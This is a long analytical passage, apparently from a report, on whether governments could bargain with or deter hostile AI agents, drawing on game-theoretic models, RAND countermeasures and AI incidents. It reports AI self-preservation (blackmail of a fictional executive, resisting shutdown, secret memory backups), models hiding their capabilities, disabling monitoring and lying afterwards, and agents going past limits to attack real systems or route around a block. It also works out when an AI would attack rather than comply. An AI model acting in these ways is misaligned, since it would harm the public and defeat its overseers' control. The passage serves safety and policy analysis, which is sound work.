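The growing side may gain by limiting its own growth. Fearon notes that in earlier centuries, states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make compensating gains, which gave the rivals less reason to attack. In the two-round example, peace would be possible if the AI system could hold its later chance of winning at 30 per cent. The humans would need at least 1.44 over the two rounds, so the AI system could keep up to 0.56, more than three times what it could expect from a war. The agents in the grid case might accept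 a fixed number of servers, leave their own weights unchanged, and let the government keep an off-switch.

Goldstein recommends that humans cap increases in AI capabilities for this reason. Humans can impose a cap only on systems they still control. If a system agrees to cap itself, the government must be able to check that it is complying. Inspecting the servers the government knows about would not reveal whether a copy elsewhere was training a successor.

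### Better than fighting, worse than before

A settlement can last and still be bad for humans. Suppose that humans would lose half of what they have in a fight. They would rather keep 60 per cent than fight, but they would still have 40 per cent less than in a world without the AI system. Mohseni (2026) builds a model around this difference in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*. Bargaining protects each side's disagreement point, which is what it would get without a deal, but the theory doesn't guarantee that humans will keep what they had before AI. The model covers the long-run division of resources between humans and AI systems, including AI systems that are not hostile.

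Humans get a share x of one unit of resources, and the AI system gets 1 − x. The human payoff is

1 − e^(−sx),

where s is how productive resources are in human hands. Before AI, humans had the whole unit and s was 1, so their payoff was 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.63. AI raises s, and humans are then as well off as before when sx = 1. The share they need is therefore 1/s. If AI makes resources ten times as productive, humans need a tenth of them.

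The AI system has a goal of its own, and its capability, κ, is how much it can achieve towards that goal with each unit of resources. It works at full productivity only if humans get at least a minimum share that maintains the labour, institutions and infrastructure it relies on. Otherwise its productivity falls to a fraction θ, which measures its independence. A system with θ = 0 can achieve nothing without humans, and one with θ = 1 loses nothing by doing without them. Its total payoff is

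(1 − α) × goal output + α × human payoff,

where α measures how much it cares about humans. Mohseni calls α the system's alignment.

If the two sides fail to agree, humans lose a fraction of the payoff they had before AI. The AI system loses output equal to a fraction c of the most it could produce with all the resources, so c measures how much loss humans can impose on it.

Take a fully independent AI system with no care for humans, so that θ = 1 and α = 0. A settlement gives it κ(1 − x), and a failure to agree gives it κ(1 − c). It prefers the settlement only if x is less than c. Humans are better off than before AI only if x is greater than 1/s. Both conditions can hold only if

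c > 1/s.

If AI has made resources ten times as productive, humans must be able to destroy more than 10 per cent of everything the AI system could produce in order to end up with more than they had before AI. If they can destroy only 5 per cent, they may still get a peaceful settlement, but it will leave them with less than they had before.

An AI system that still needs humans has a further reason to concede something. The condition then becomes

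(1 − θ) + c > 1/s,

where 1 − θ is the share of output that it would lose without human help. If it would lose 6 per cent without that help and humans could destroy another 3 per cent, it would concede less than the tenth that they need.

Greater capability does not by itself weaken the leverage that comes from the AI system's dependence on humans, because it raises what the system gains from human help and what it can achieve alone in the same proportion. But it does weaken the leverage that comes from threatened damage if the amount humans can destroy stays fixed. Suppose that humans can destroy 20 units of output. If the AI system can produce 100 units, c (the damage as a share of output) is 0.2. If it grows until it can produce 400, c falls to 0.05.

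Meeting the condition makes a good settlement possible but does not guarantee one. Mohseni predicts the outcome with the Nash bargaining solution, a standard formula. It weights each side's gain over what it would get without a deal by that side's bargaining power, meaning advantages such as patience and speed. When the AI system has nearly all the bargaining power, it gives humans only what it must to keep them working, or what they could get without a deal if that is more.

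Suppose resources are ten times as productive, a share of 0.05 is enough to keep humans working, and a failed negotiation would leave humans with half their earlier payoff. Humans would then end up with about 0.39, compared with 0.63 before AI, even if the AI system depended on them completely.

The AI system's dependence on people also helps only those it cannot replace. If several groups can supply the same thing, they undercut each other until each gets no more than it would have had without a deal. Mohseni computes an example in which a twentieth of the population controls the computing and supply chains that the AI system needs. Even if the AI system does not care about this group at all, the group stays above its earlier standard of living until θ reaches 0.92. The rest of the population needs a high degree of care to do the same when θ is only 0.5. In the grid case, a hosting company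 gains little leverage by refusing to rent servers to the agents if another company will rent to them.

### What would have to replace leverage?

Once the AI system needs nothing from humans and they cannot hurt it, only care for humans can keep them as well off as before. If such a system also has all the bargaining power, Mohseni shows that α must be greater than

κ/(κ + m),

where m is how much humans would gain from a little more resources at the point where they are exactly as well off as before AI. With s = 10, m is about 3.7. A capability of 10 then requires α to be at least 0.73, and a capability of 1,000 requires at least 0.996. The particular values depend on the units in which one measures the two payoffs. What matters is that the requirement approaches perfect alignment as κ grows.

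It does so only if the AI system's goals are insatiable, so that each extra unit of resources becomes worth ever more to the system relative to its worth to humans. Mohseni assumes this without proving it. In his numerical tests of 16,384 combinations of settings, about 42 per cent of the combinations require an α of 0.9 or more when the value of resources to the AI system grows with its capability, and none do when it does not. These percentages depend on the ranges he chose to test and are not estimates of probability.

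He also models the transition to an independent AI system. In the first period, humans can halt the transition and keep their current terms. If they let it continue, they must accept whatever terms they can get from a stronger system. They halt it whenever those later terms would be worse, even if a binding promise would have made both sides better off.

In his numerical example, this wasteful halt occurs in 65 per cent of the possible later situations when the AI system does not care about humans, and in 86 per cent when α is 0.8. It disappears only when α rises above about 0.995. Partial alignment makes a halt more common because it gives humans very good terms in the first period, so they have more to lose by continuing. The example assumes that humans can still stop the system, but a government facing agents outside its control may not be able to.

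Humans must also know when to halt, but a plan to halt capable systems gives those systems a reason to appear less capable. Suppose that continuing is worth 10 to an AI system and that tests have a 30 per cent chance of exposing a system that hides its abilities. Hiding is then worthwhile if it lowers the system's payoff by less than 7. Mohseni proves that highly capable systems all hide their abilities, including the aligned ones, as long as such systems are not too common. A government that catches a system hiding learns that the system is capable, but in this model it learns nothing about whether the system is misaligned. He therefore advises against basing the decision to halt on capability alone.

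Alignment may also fail to last in a population of AI systems. Aligned systems leave some resources to humans while misaligned ones keep everything, and Mohseni assumes that systems spread faster when they keep more. Misaligned systems then spread unless their expected penalty is greater than the share that aligned systems give up.

Suppose aligned systems leave humans a tenth of their resources, and monitors catch half of the misaligned systems and take 30 per cent of theirs. The expected penalty for misalignment is then 15 per cent, which is more than the tenth that aligned systems give up, so the misaligned systems die out. If monitors catch only a fifth, the penalty falls to 6 per cent and misaligned systems take over. If the monitors are themselves AI systems from the same population, misaligned systems would take over even in the first example once they made up more than a third of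 the population, because too few honest monitors would be left.

These results are proofs about a model, not measurements of real AI systems. Mohseni assumes that as AI systems grow more capable, they will become more independent, human threats will become less harmful to them, their bargaining power will rise, and conflict will become more damaging for humans. But new kinds of work might keep appearing for people, so AI systems might continue to depend on them. Humans might also find threats whose harm to AI systems grows as fast as AI output. The results would then still hold for each set of parameter values, but the pessimistic path would not follow.

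### Would a misaligned AI rather compromise?

Matthew Barnett of Mechanize, which builds training environments for AI models, argues that a misaligned AI system would probably rather compromise with humans than fight them. Fighting would destroy things both sides value, as in the bargaining model. He also argues that a system that no longer needs humans has less reason to harm them. In a much richer economy, people could live well on a small fraction of output, so a system with limited goals would give up little by leaving them that share.

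One reply accepts that the two sides would settle but doubts that the terms would be good for humans. An independent AI system that doesn't care about humans will not concede more than it would lose by fighting. If it would lose one part in ten thousand, that is the most humans can get. People might live on such a small share of a vast future economy, but they would need a larger share to survive until that economy existed. At the population density of Bangladesh, about 1,300 people per square kilometre, eight billion people would need some 6 million square kilometres, or roughly 4 per cent of the world's land, not counting most of the farmland that feeds them.

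If an AI system's goal were to expand as fast as possible, resources might be most valuable to it in the early years, because any delay then would slow all its later growth. Leaving humans enough land and energy could hinder its expansion a lot at the start but only a little in the long run.

Mohseni agrees with Barnett that an AI system with limited goals has little reason to harm people who care only about consumption. But people may also want to keep the ability to correct the system, and correction threatens its goals however rich the economy is. Some alignment is then necessary even if the system seeks only limited resources. Mohseni also accepts that humans lose nothing if the system can achieve its goals without taking anything they have. But they would lose something, even without a war, if it outbid them for land, energy and materials.

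Another defence of the optimistic view relies on comparative advantage. Even if AI systems are better than people at every task, both can gain when people do the work where they are least far behind, because the supply of AI is limited. The economics writer Noah Smith uses this argument to suggest that well-paid jobs could survive.

Comparative advantage explains why two parties trade, but it doesn't guarantee that either will earn enough to live on. If human work adds 2 per cent to an AI system's output and humans need 10 per cent of the resources, the system would do better to take the resources and lose the work. Smith himself recognises an exception: if AI owners can turn energy into more computing power, they could gain by starving people and using the energy. Horses and mules could still do useful work after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them, but their number in the United States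 fell by more than half.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, hold that a system much stronger than humanity would have no reason to bargain, because it would lose almost nothing by fighting. In their view, sparing humans would require few resources, but that would not give the system a reason to do it. In Mohseni's model, this is the case where θ is 1 and both c and α are close to zero, so the largest share the system would concede is also close to zero. Goldstein leaves such systems out of his analysis of war, and he and the legal scholar Peter Salib also exclude them from their proposal for AI property and contract rights.

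Barnett and his critics therefore disagree mainly about facts that nobody has yet observed. To show that compromise would protect people, Barnett would need evidence that a powerful AI system would have a reason to concede the share they need. The reason could be that it still depends on humans, fears the damage they could do, has limited goals, or cares somewhat about people. He would also have to explain why the system would keep the deal as it grew stronger.

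Yudkowsky and Soares would have to show that a system could run its own power stations, chip factories and repairs without people, that it could defeat humanity while losing almost nothing, and that it would want the resources people live on. They would also have to show that it could get there before humans stopped it or secured terms that would still bind it later. The agents in the grid case have not reached that point. They need rented servers and have to threaten a blackout to keep them, so they have a reason to bargain now. A government would have to ask how long that reason would last if it left the servers running.

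## Can a state deter a hostile AI, and with what?

As long as the agents in the grid case need rented servers, a government could threaten to take those servers away without offering a settlement. Schelling's requirements still apply, so the agents would have to understand and believe both the threat and the promise to spare them if they comply. *Refining MAIM* (2025), a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) essay on deterrence between states, adds practical conditions. The opponent must be unable to commit the forbidden act without crossing a line, and the side making the threat must be able to detect the crossing. That side must also be able and willing to carry out the threat, even if doing so harms its own interests. The threatened loss must outweigh what the opponent would gain, and the opponent must respond to such incentives. A government that faces AI agents must also know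 which of them acted, or it may punish the wrong ones.

### Drawing a line and seeing who crosses it

"Do not cut the power" is a usable line because both sides would know at once if the agents crossed it. "Do not extend your access" is much weaker because the agents could collect one more password each day, and no single password would seem to justify a drastic response. MIRI calls this tactic salami slicing. Lonergan notes that great powers have struggled to deter hostile cyber activity in general but have done better at deterring specific attacks in particular circumstances, which is another reason to forbid one definite act.

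The incidents of 2026 give some evidence that setting clear limits affects how an AI behaves. Lemieux and Abouzeid describe four cases in which Claude models reached real systems while their developer, Anthropic, was testing their hacking skills. None of the instructions stated which systems the models could attack. One model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised a real company but treated being able to reach its systems as permission to attack them. When Anthropic added signs that the attack was unauthorised, the model attacked significantly less often. Anthropic made no threat, so this result is evidence only about the effect of clear limits. Clear limits were not always enough. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of 122 runs, and some did so despite correct instructions.

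Detection was slow in several of these incidents. On 12 May 2026, an OpenAI agent left a note for other agents in one of the company's software stores, and by 26 May agents were using the store to reach the internet. An OpenAI team noticed problems in late May, but the company did not respond adequately, and the break-in at Hugging Face followed on 10–12 July. Hugging Face's security software linked the early signals but did not rate them serious enough to alert the on-call team. Anthropic's first search of its records missed one of its four incidents. OpenAI says its current monitor would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in.

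It also took time to work out whose agents were responsible. When Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, it did not know which model had carried it out. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents on 20 July, eight days after the intrusion ended, although they had been running on its computers. Agents running on servers rented under false names would probably be harder to identify. Smith and colleagues report that players in the Robot Insurgency exercises came to see attribution as a key need. Punishing the wrong agents would leave the responsible ones running and show other agents that compliance does not protect them.

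### Would the system understand the threat?

RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, is an early study of how machines might misread an opponent. The researchers ran a wargame in which human players could use autonomous military systems. To show resolve, players changed how much autonomy they gave the systems, and the systems' speed led to unintended escalation. The study concludes that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding the signals that deterrence relies on, especially signals of de-escalation. This was the researchers' prediction, which the game did not measure, and they made it before language models could hold a conversation. An AI agent today could read a government's statement and explain what it meant.

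It is less clear whether the agent would believe the statement. In the most serious of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation while it was attacking real systems. An agent that reasoned like this could treat a government's ultimatum as part of a test. Agents may also accept messages they should reject. Before the Hugging Face break-in, one hesitating agent went ahead after another agent posted that authorisation had arrived. A government would need a way to prove that its threats and promises were genuine, such as a digital signature that the agents could check. Otherwise, anyone could issue threats in its name.

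Deterrence does not require fear. This answers the more basic objection, close to the doubts of Generous and colleagues, that software cannot be frightened. MIRI requires only that the opponent consider costs and benefits when deciding what to do, even if imperfectly. A player can influence a chess program's next move by attacking its queen, even though the program feels nothing.

This reply shows that deterring an AI system is possible in principle, but not that any particular system would respond to a particular threat. The change in Claude Opus 4.7's behaviour shows that information about permission can alter what a model does, but information about a penalty might not have the same effect. Experimenters have also told models in simulated companies that they faced replacement, and some resorted to blackmail.

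Penalties can also make misbehaviour harder to detect. Lemieux and Abouzeid cite experiments in which researchers penalised what a model wrote in its visible reasoning, after which the reasoning became less useful for monitoring. They compare this with restrictive deterrence, the criminologists' term for when offenders respond to the risk of punishment by changing how they offend instead of stopping. The analogy is loose, because a penalty in training changes the model itself, while a threat changes only what a running system expects. But it still suggests that a government that punishes the hostile acts it detects may then detect fewer, even if just as many occur.

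Generous and colleagues suggest studying dangerous AI systems in realistic environments on a machine with no network connection. Researchers could use this setup to test whether a system changes its plans when the penalty changes, before a government relies on the result.

### What could a hostile AI lose?

The most obvious target is the computers the agents run on. Agents that lose a server lose money, time and perhaps data, but they can move if they can rent another. Erasing what they have built may not hold them back for long. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI rebuilt the software store that its agents had been using as a message board. The rebuild deleted all their messages, but agents had set the board up again by 8 July.

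A government could threaten to delete every copy of a hostile AI. Suppose there are 20 copies and investigators have a 90 per cent chance of finding each one, independently of the others. The chance of finding all 20 is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. If the agents care only that at least one copy survives, they have an 88 per cent chance of getting what they want. If they value each copy separately, they would lose 90 per cent of what they value, on average. The government would need to know which of these the agents care about, and the incidents of 2026 suggest that agents from the same model may differ on this.

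Punishing one copy of an AI may not deter another. The threat of prison can deter a person because whoever commits the crime is the one who would be imprisoned. An AI agent that starts an attack may have finished its task before anyone responds, and a different copy may suffer the consequences. The threat then works only if the first copy cares what happens to the second, or if both care about some larger result that the punishment would affect.

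The most effective threat may be to that larger result, the success of the system's goals. If the agents wanted the servers to finish a research project, the government could threaten to destroy the data or publish the results. But it would have to know the goal. *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI*, an online essay that considers kill switches as leverage, describes an imaginary system called LLM-X, which escapes because it thinks designing its own successor is too risky. LLM-X cannot ensure that a successor would share its goals, a problem AI developers have not solved either. Deleting all its copies would therefore end its goals too. The threat of deletion would be much weaker once LLM-X could reliably pass its goals on.

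### A condition for holding back

The following condition is an illustration with invented numbers, not a measurement of any real system. Let V be what the agents gain if the government leaves them alone, and let s be the chance that it shuts them down even though they comply. Let G be what they gain from a successful attack, q the chance that the government stops the attack, and L any further loss they suffer if it does. The agents hold back if

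(1 − s)V ≥ (1 − q)G − qL.

The left side is the average value of complying, and the right side is that of attacking. Suppose V is 10, G is 30, q is 0.8 and L is 0. Attacking is then worth 0.2 × 30 = 6. If the agents think the chance s that the government will shut them down anyway is 0.5, complying is worth only 5, so they attack. If they think s is 0.1, complying is worth 9, so they hold back. The government is equally able to stop an attack in both cases, but the agents find its promise more believable in the second. With these numbers, they hold back as long as s is no more than 0.4.

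Now suppose the agents are certain that the government will delete them whatever they do. Complying is worth nothing, so if L is 0 they attack even if their chance of success is tiny. To deter them, the government would have to threaten a further loss of at least 7.5. Threatening deletion adds no loss, because the agents already expect it. The government would have to threaten something else they valued, perhaps copies it would otherwise have spared.

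Better tools for finding the agents can make them more likely to attack. Suppose a new search method raises the chance of stopping an attack from 0.8 to 0.85, but also makes the agents think the government is more likely to hunt them down after they comply, raising s from 0.1 to 0.6. The value of complying falls from 9 to 4, while the value of attacking falls only from 6 to 4.5, so agents that had been holding back now attack.

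Even a small risk of shutdown adds up, since agents that face a 1 per cent chance each week have about a 65 per cent chance of being shut down within two years. Saklakov finds that when fighting itself causes no losses and the risk of shutdown is 1 per cent per period, a system does better by fighting if it values each later period at more than about 91 per cent of the one before. His model leaves out the chance that an attack fails, which the condition here includes. That chance makes holding back more attractive, but it doesn't remove the need for a promise that stays believable over time.

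A government could not calculate the result in a real crisis, because it would not know V or G and would have to guess what the agents believed about s and q. The condition is more useful for comparing policies, since it shows which of these quantities each policy would change.

### The force behind the threat

The strength of a threat to destroy a hostile AI system depends on the state's means of carrying it out. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, RAND, PE-A4361-1, November 2025) examines three ways to attack a system that has spread around the world and poses an imminent, catastrophic danger. Vermeer considers only measures with potentially global reach that the United States could take alone and at short notice. He leaves out efforts to deter, coerce or persuade the system, though he thinks they would probably be critical parts of an overall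 strategy. Any conclusions about deterrence must therefore be inferred from his account of what these measures could do.

The most destructive option is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, which a nuclear warhead produces when it explodes far above the ground. The pulse creates high voltages in wires and circuits, which could destroy the computers, communications and power lines that the AI system needs. At its peak strength of about 50,000 volts per metre, it induces 500 volts in a one-centimetre antenna, which can be enough to ruin small components.

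According to Vermeer, the pulse from one warhead would exceed three-quarters of its peak strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the size of Iceland. Covering the mainland United States at that strength would take 50 to 100 warheads, and a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. The attacker would have to wait between explosions for the atmosphere to recover. A metal-sided building without windows reduces the field inside to a tenth of its strength outside, and large data centres may be among the better-shielded buildings. Nobody can know how much damage a pulse would do without setting one off.

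The attack would do enormous harm to people, who would lose electricity, communications and computers, all of which they might need to go on fighting. An AI system with backups or shielded robots could end up stronger relative to humanity than before. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the launches for the start of a nuclear war and retaliate. Vermeer doubts that all the conditions for using this option could be met, especially on a global scale.

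A global internet shutdown would aim to stop the system from copying itself and to cut its copies off from one another. Vermeer describes several ways to attempt it:

- **Routing.** Networks use the border gateway protocol to tell each other which addresses they can reach. If the largest network companies all withdrew this information at once, nearly the whole internet would probably become unreachable. The United States would need control over almost all of these companies, and most of them are probably based abroad.
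- **Names.** The domain name system turns website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run its 13 root servers, nine of them with headquarters in the United States and the rest in allied countries, so this part of the internet may be easier to shut down. But stored copies of the address records would keep many names working for about a day, and an AI system could use the numerical addresses directly.
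- **Physical connections.** The world has more than 1,000 exchange points where networks meet and more than 600 active or planned submarine cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchanges and some key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. Satellites, domestic lines and private links would still carry some of it.

Any of these measures would disrupt banks, emergency services, traffic control and industry. They would only contain the AI system, so people would still have to find and delete it, and organise the search without the internet.

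The remaining option is to release software against the system. Vermeer describes "digital vermin", which would spread between computers and use up the processing power the hostile system needs, and a "hunter/killer AI", which would find the system and delete it. These tools would do less damage to things people rely on, and Vermeer considers them more likely to work than the other options, but they remain speculative. A hunter with enough freedom to defeat the hostile system might also escape human control, and tighter limits might cause it to lose. A kill switch in the vermin would let people stop them later, but the hostile system could discover it and use it first. The hunter would have a clear advantage in computing power, because its makers could give it whole data centres while its opponent would have to steal capacity.

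Events since Vermeer wrote have strengthened both sides of this assessment. The agents that broke into Hugging Face combined previously unknown security flaws and ran their own code on dozens of servers, so AI systems now have much of the skill a hunter would need. They also did this without their developer's knowledge, which is the danger Vermeer had in mind. A hunter could damage deterrence in another way, because agents have little reason to comply if the government cannot call it off. Lonergan points out that states find it harder to offer reassurance once they have delegated decisions to AI in ways they cannot easily reverse.

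### When a threat is too large to believe

The agents in the grid case can threaten one region with a blackout. An electromagnetic pulse would cause a much larger blackout, so the agents would have good reason to doubt a government threat to respond with a pulse. They might know Vermeer's reasons as well as the government does. Generous and colleagues warn that developers already train AI systems on public discussions of how to counter them.

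The expected loss from a threat, which is its size multiplied by how likely the opponent thinks the government is to carry it out, therefore matters more than its size alone. In the example where s is 0.5, the agents hold back if they expect a further loss of at least 1.25 when an attack fails. If they see a 5 per cent chance of losing 20, the expected loss is only 1, so they attack. If they see a 90 per cent chance of losing 2, the expected loss is 1.8, so they hold back.

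This favours smaller, more precise threats. Vermeer notes that where the authorities can identify specific targets, cutting the power to a group of data centres would probably be better than a pulse. A government could easily carry out that threat, but only against servers it had found. It could start with one group of servers and move on to others. MIRI suggests that such gradual escalation can help to demonstrate resolve, but it would also give the agents time to leave the next servers before their power was cut.

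Drastic threats become easier to believe as the danger grows. A government that expected an AI system to kill most of its population would have little left to lose by shutting down the internet. Such threats may therefore have some value in deterring an attempt to destroy humanity, but almost none in deterring a regional blackout. Even then, they would deter the system only if it expected the threatened action to work.

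Attacks on computer systems often seem to do only partial damage. A MIRI essay cites an estimate that Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear equipment, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. The essay also reports on tabletop exercises in which players acting for the United States and China sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed development but did not stop it.

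Another exercise, held in Washington, drew on *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues. When an AI system openly turned against human control, the players, who included AI specialists and former officials, responded with an international shutdown, unplugging the servers. One participant later wrote that the shutdown took a few months. By then, a much more capable system was hiding on a few computers. Most of the players concluded that they had lost, because it would eventually find a way to expand. They had also switched off the other AI systems that might have helped them fight it.

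This is one person's account of a game, and the players' judgement about what the system would have done next is not evidence that it could have done it. The exercise still shows why a shutdown may be a weak threat even if governments are willing to order one. If a system expects the shutdown to take months and miss some copies, it will estimate q at well below 1.

### Stopping the attack instead of punishing it

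Denial avoids several of these problems. The grid operator could take the most important circuit breakers off the network, keep crews who can work them by hand, and practise restarting the grid without computers. None of this requires the government to know which agents are responsible or what they value, or to be willing to accept terrible losses afterwards.

In the condition for holding back, denial raises q, the chance of stopping the attack. It also lowers G, because the agents gain less from a blackout that engineers can end in an hour. If manual controls cut G from 30 to 15, attacking is worth 3 instead of 6, and the agents hold back as long as s is no more than 0.7. To get the same result by punishment, the government would have to threaten a further loss of 3.75 and make the agents certain it would follow through. Manual controls also do not raise s, because they do not help anyone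 find the agents.

Human checks of this kind have stopped AI agents before. In the AI Security Institute's tests, an agent researched the people who maintained a software project and invented several identities to persuade one of them to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused. In another case, a member of the public ran the agent's code in an isolated environment, where it could do no harm. OpenAI has reported that misconduct fell a hundredfold when its agents ran under the controls it uses in its products. Lemieux and Abouzeid caution that such controls are used together, so one cannot tell from this figure which of them worked.

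Agents that find one route closed may look for another. In the spring of 2026, a security service blocked an agent that was trying to download a public dataset from an Australian health agency. Minutes later, the agent probed the agency's site for a weakness, then fetched the same file from one of the agency's test servers. Agents that could no longer control the circuit breakers might turn to the water supply. A government would have to protect many targets to about the same standard, or strong defences at some would only divert the agents to those that were less protected.

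Denial can also fail when the prize is very large. MIRI notes that denial is usually more stable than punishment and less likely to cause escalation, but that it may not deter unless an attack is almost certain to fail. If a successful attack were worth 300 to the agents, an attempt with a 95 per cent chance of being stopped would still be worth 15 on average, more than the 10 they could get from a completely reliable promise to leave them alone.

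A defence that the agents don't know about can defeat an attack but cannot deter one. A government that builds a defence in secret to avoid provoking an early attack should therefore announce it once it is complete. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* points out that defences able to withstand a hostile superintelligent system would also protect against people who used such a system as a weapon.

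### What would make an attack on humanity unattractive?

The online essay *Extinction Attacks* looks at the most extreme case from the attacker's side. It assumes a superintelligent system that has goals alien to people and wants above all to avoid being switched off, and asks why such a system might still not try to destroy humanity.

A hostile AI might hold back partly because its attack could fail. A system that planned to use an engineered disease could not test it on the scale required, and a disease meant to kill billions might kill only hundreds of millions. More preparation would make the weapon more reliable but would also give people more time to discover the plan. If the attack killed 100 million people and the survivors knew who was responsible, they would probably search every server in the world for the system's weights, leaving it worse off than if it had done nothing.

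A successful attack could also destroy the AI itself. A nuclear war that destroyed the world's cities might destroy most of the data centres too. If the computers survived, the AI would need electricity within hours or days. Its chips would wear out within a few years, and before then it would have to take over the mining, manufacturing, shipping and repair work needed to replace them. Without enough robots or obedient human workers in many countries, it would be safe for a few years and then stop running. The agents in the grid case may face a smaller version of this problem, because cutting the region's power could shut down their own servers.

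The essay proposes five ways to make such an attack less attractive. People could keep AI hardware production dependent on human labour, keep data centres connected to national power grids, and track chips so that no large group of computers goes unmonitored. They could also adopt a policy of deleting the weights of any model that attempts such an attack, and respond strongly to other global threats to show how they would react to a disaster of unknown cause. The first three measures are forms of denial. Deletion is punishment, so it works only if people do not also delete the weights of systems that comply.

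No data support these arguments, and they apply only to a system that plans carefully for its own survival, not to one that would accept destruction to achieve a goal or one that caused a catastrophe by mistake. The essay describes other strategies for a system that decides not to attack. It could negotiate with people, pursue its goals in secret, or gain their trust over decades until they had handed it enough power. All of these leave it free to attack later. The essay therefore recommends making negotiation the system's best option indefinitely, because secrecy gives it practice in avoiding detection and a gradual takeover makes an eventual attack easier.

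A state would struggle to keep an AI dependent on human workers for that long. According to the essay, a system would wait until it had enough robots or obedient workers to produce chips faster than the old ones fail. Companies have strong commercial reasons to build those robots, so to keep this protection, a government would have to stop them from automating work that robots could do more cheaply.

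## How do present AI systems behave when they are threatened, cornered or offered a deal?

Researchers have tested whether AI models behave differently when the consequences change. The tests used simulated companies, simulated nuclear crises and, in one experiment, real money. The incidents of 2026 add a few cases from outside simulations, but none involves a stand-off between an AI agent and a government.

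### Models that face replacement

The best-known tests are the blackmail experiments that Anthropic published in June 2025. *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself* (Salib, 2025) explains that the researchers gave each of 16 models a job handling email at a fictional company, often with a harmless goal such as promoting American industry. From the emails, the model could learn that an executive called Kyle planned to shut it down at five o'clock and replace it, and that he was having an affair. In some versions, it could also learn that colleagues had tried and failed to change his mind.

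Five leading models threatened to expose him in most of their runs. Fortune (2025) gives rates of 96 per cent for Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta, and 79 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. In control runs with no threat of replacement, none of the models blackmailed anyone.

The experiment did not test how models respond to a threat they can escape by complying, so it does not show that deterrent threats backfire. Kyle had already decided to replace the model, so it could not save itself by complying. The earlier condition for holding back predicts an attack in that case.

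Claude's message to Kyle had all the parts of a coercive threat, including a promise to keep his secret if he complied: "Cancel the 5pm wipe, and this information remains confidential." Kyle could not have held Claude to that promise, because it would still have had the emails the next time he considered replacing it.

In some runs, the model was told that its replacement would have the same goals. A system that cared only about its goals would lose nothing from such a replacement, yet models still resorted to blackmail. Claude Opus 4 wrote in its reasoning that it could not verify the claim. It may not have believed what it was told. It may also have been reproducing a familiar story about machines that resist being shut down, in which case it would have found some other reason to resist. We can't tell which from its written reasoning, which may not reflect why it acted.

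Assuring models that they were safe did not always prevent misconduct either. In another test, the company's new direction conflicted with the model's assigned goal, and an apparent competitor asked the model for confidential plans. The researchers made clear that the model would not be punished or replaced if it refused. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o leaked the plans in 4 and 6 per cent of runs, while GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Google's Gemini models did so in 99 or 100 per cent. A government that promised to leave the agents' servers running would therefore remove only one of the agents' possible reasons to act against it.

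In the most extreme scenario, the executive was running out of oxygen in a locked server room and the model could cancel the emergency alert. On average, models cancelled it in about 60 per cent of runs, although Claude Sonnet 3.7 never did. Anthropic itself called this set-up "extremely contrived".

The researchers had deliberately closed off the harmless alternatives. Salib expects that many models would have tried persuasion first if they had not read that it had already failed, but this is not a measured result. Explicitly telling the models not to blackmail anyone or leak information reduced the misconduct but did not eliminate it, as Chin notes in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026), a review of this research.

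### Orders to shut down

A government might start by ordering the agents to stop. In 2025, Palisade Research, an independent laboratory, tested how models respond to shutdown by giving them a series of maths problems and warning them that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. According to Chin, OpenAI's o3 model interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs without an instruction to comply, but in only 7 of 100 runs with one. Claude and Gemini models almost always allowed the shutdown.

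Palisade strengthened the instruction in October 2025, and resistance fell, but Grok 4 still interfered about 90 per cent of the time. Models also resisted more when Palisade told them they would never run again.

Palisade suggests that training may be partly responsible. Developers reward models for correct answers to maths and coding problems, which may teach them to work around obstacles. If so, agents that ignore an order to leave a power grid may be persisting with a task, and cancelling the task might work better than threatening them. The change in o3's behaviour suggests that a clear order can have a large effect, but that order came from the model's operator. Agents might give less weight to an order from a government that had never operated them.

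It may also be hard to tell whether an agent has obeyed. In 2024 Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, gave OpenAI's o1 a strong goal and let it discover that it was due to be replaced. The model tried to disable its monitoring in about 5 per cent of runs and to copy itself in about 2 per cent. In a related test, it secretly altered results to suit its goal in 19 per cent of runs. When researchers later asked about its conduct, the model denied what it had done or gave a different explanation in 99 per cent of cases. Apollo presented this as a test of what the model could do, not of what it normally does. Without the strong goal, the model tried to disable monitoring in less than 1 per cent of runs.

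*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent simulation in which Google's Gemini model had instructions to comply gracefully if its operator shut it down. When the operator began to close the project, the model published a backup of its memory and asked readers to copy it. When the operator told it to remove the backup, it removed the public request but kept a secret copy. This is a single transcript from a deliberate search for failures, so it doesn't show how often models do this. But it illustrates a problem for the government in the grid case, which might be unable to tell agents that had given up their access from agents that had kept a hidden way to regain it.

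### What has changed in newer models

In May 2026, Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reported that no Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 had blackmailed anyone in the original test. Anthropic now thinks that earlier models' blackmail came mostly from the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast amount of text. Later safety training had consisted largely of ordinary chat, which did not do enough to discourage misconduct in agents that use tools.

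Anthropic first trained a model on examples of good conduct in situations very similar to its tests. This reduced misconduct only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also included the model's ethical reasoning, the rate fell to 3 per cent. A much smaller set of examples, in which the model advised users facing ethical dilemmas, worked equally well even though it was quite unlike the tests.

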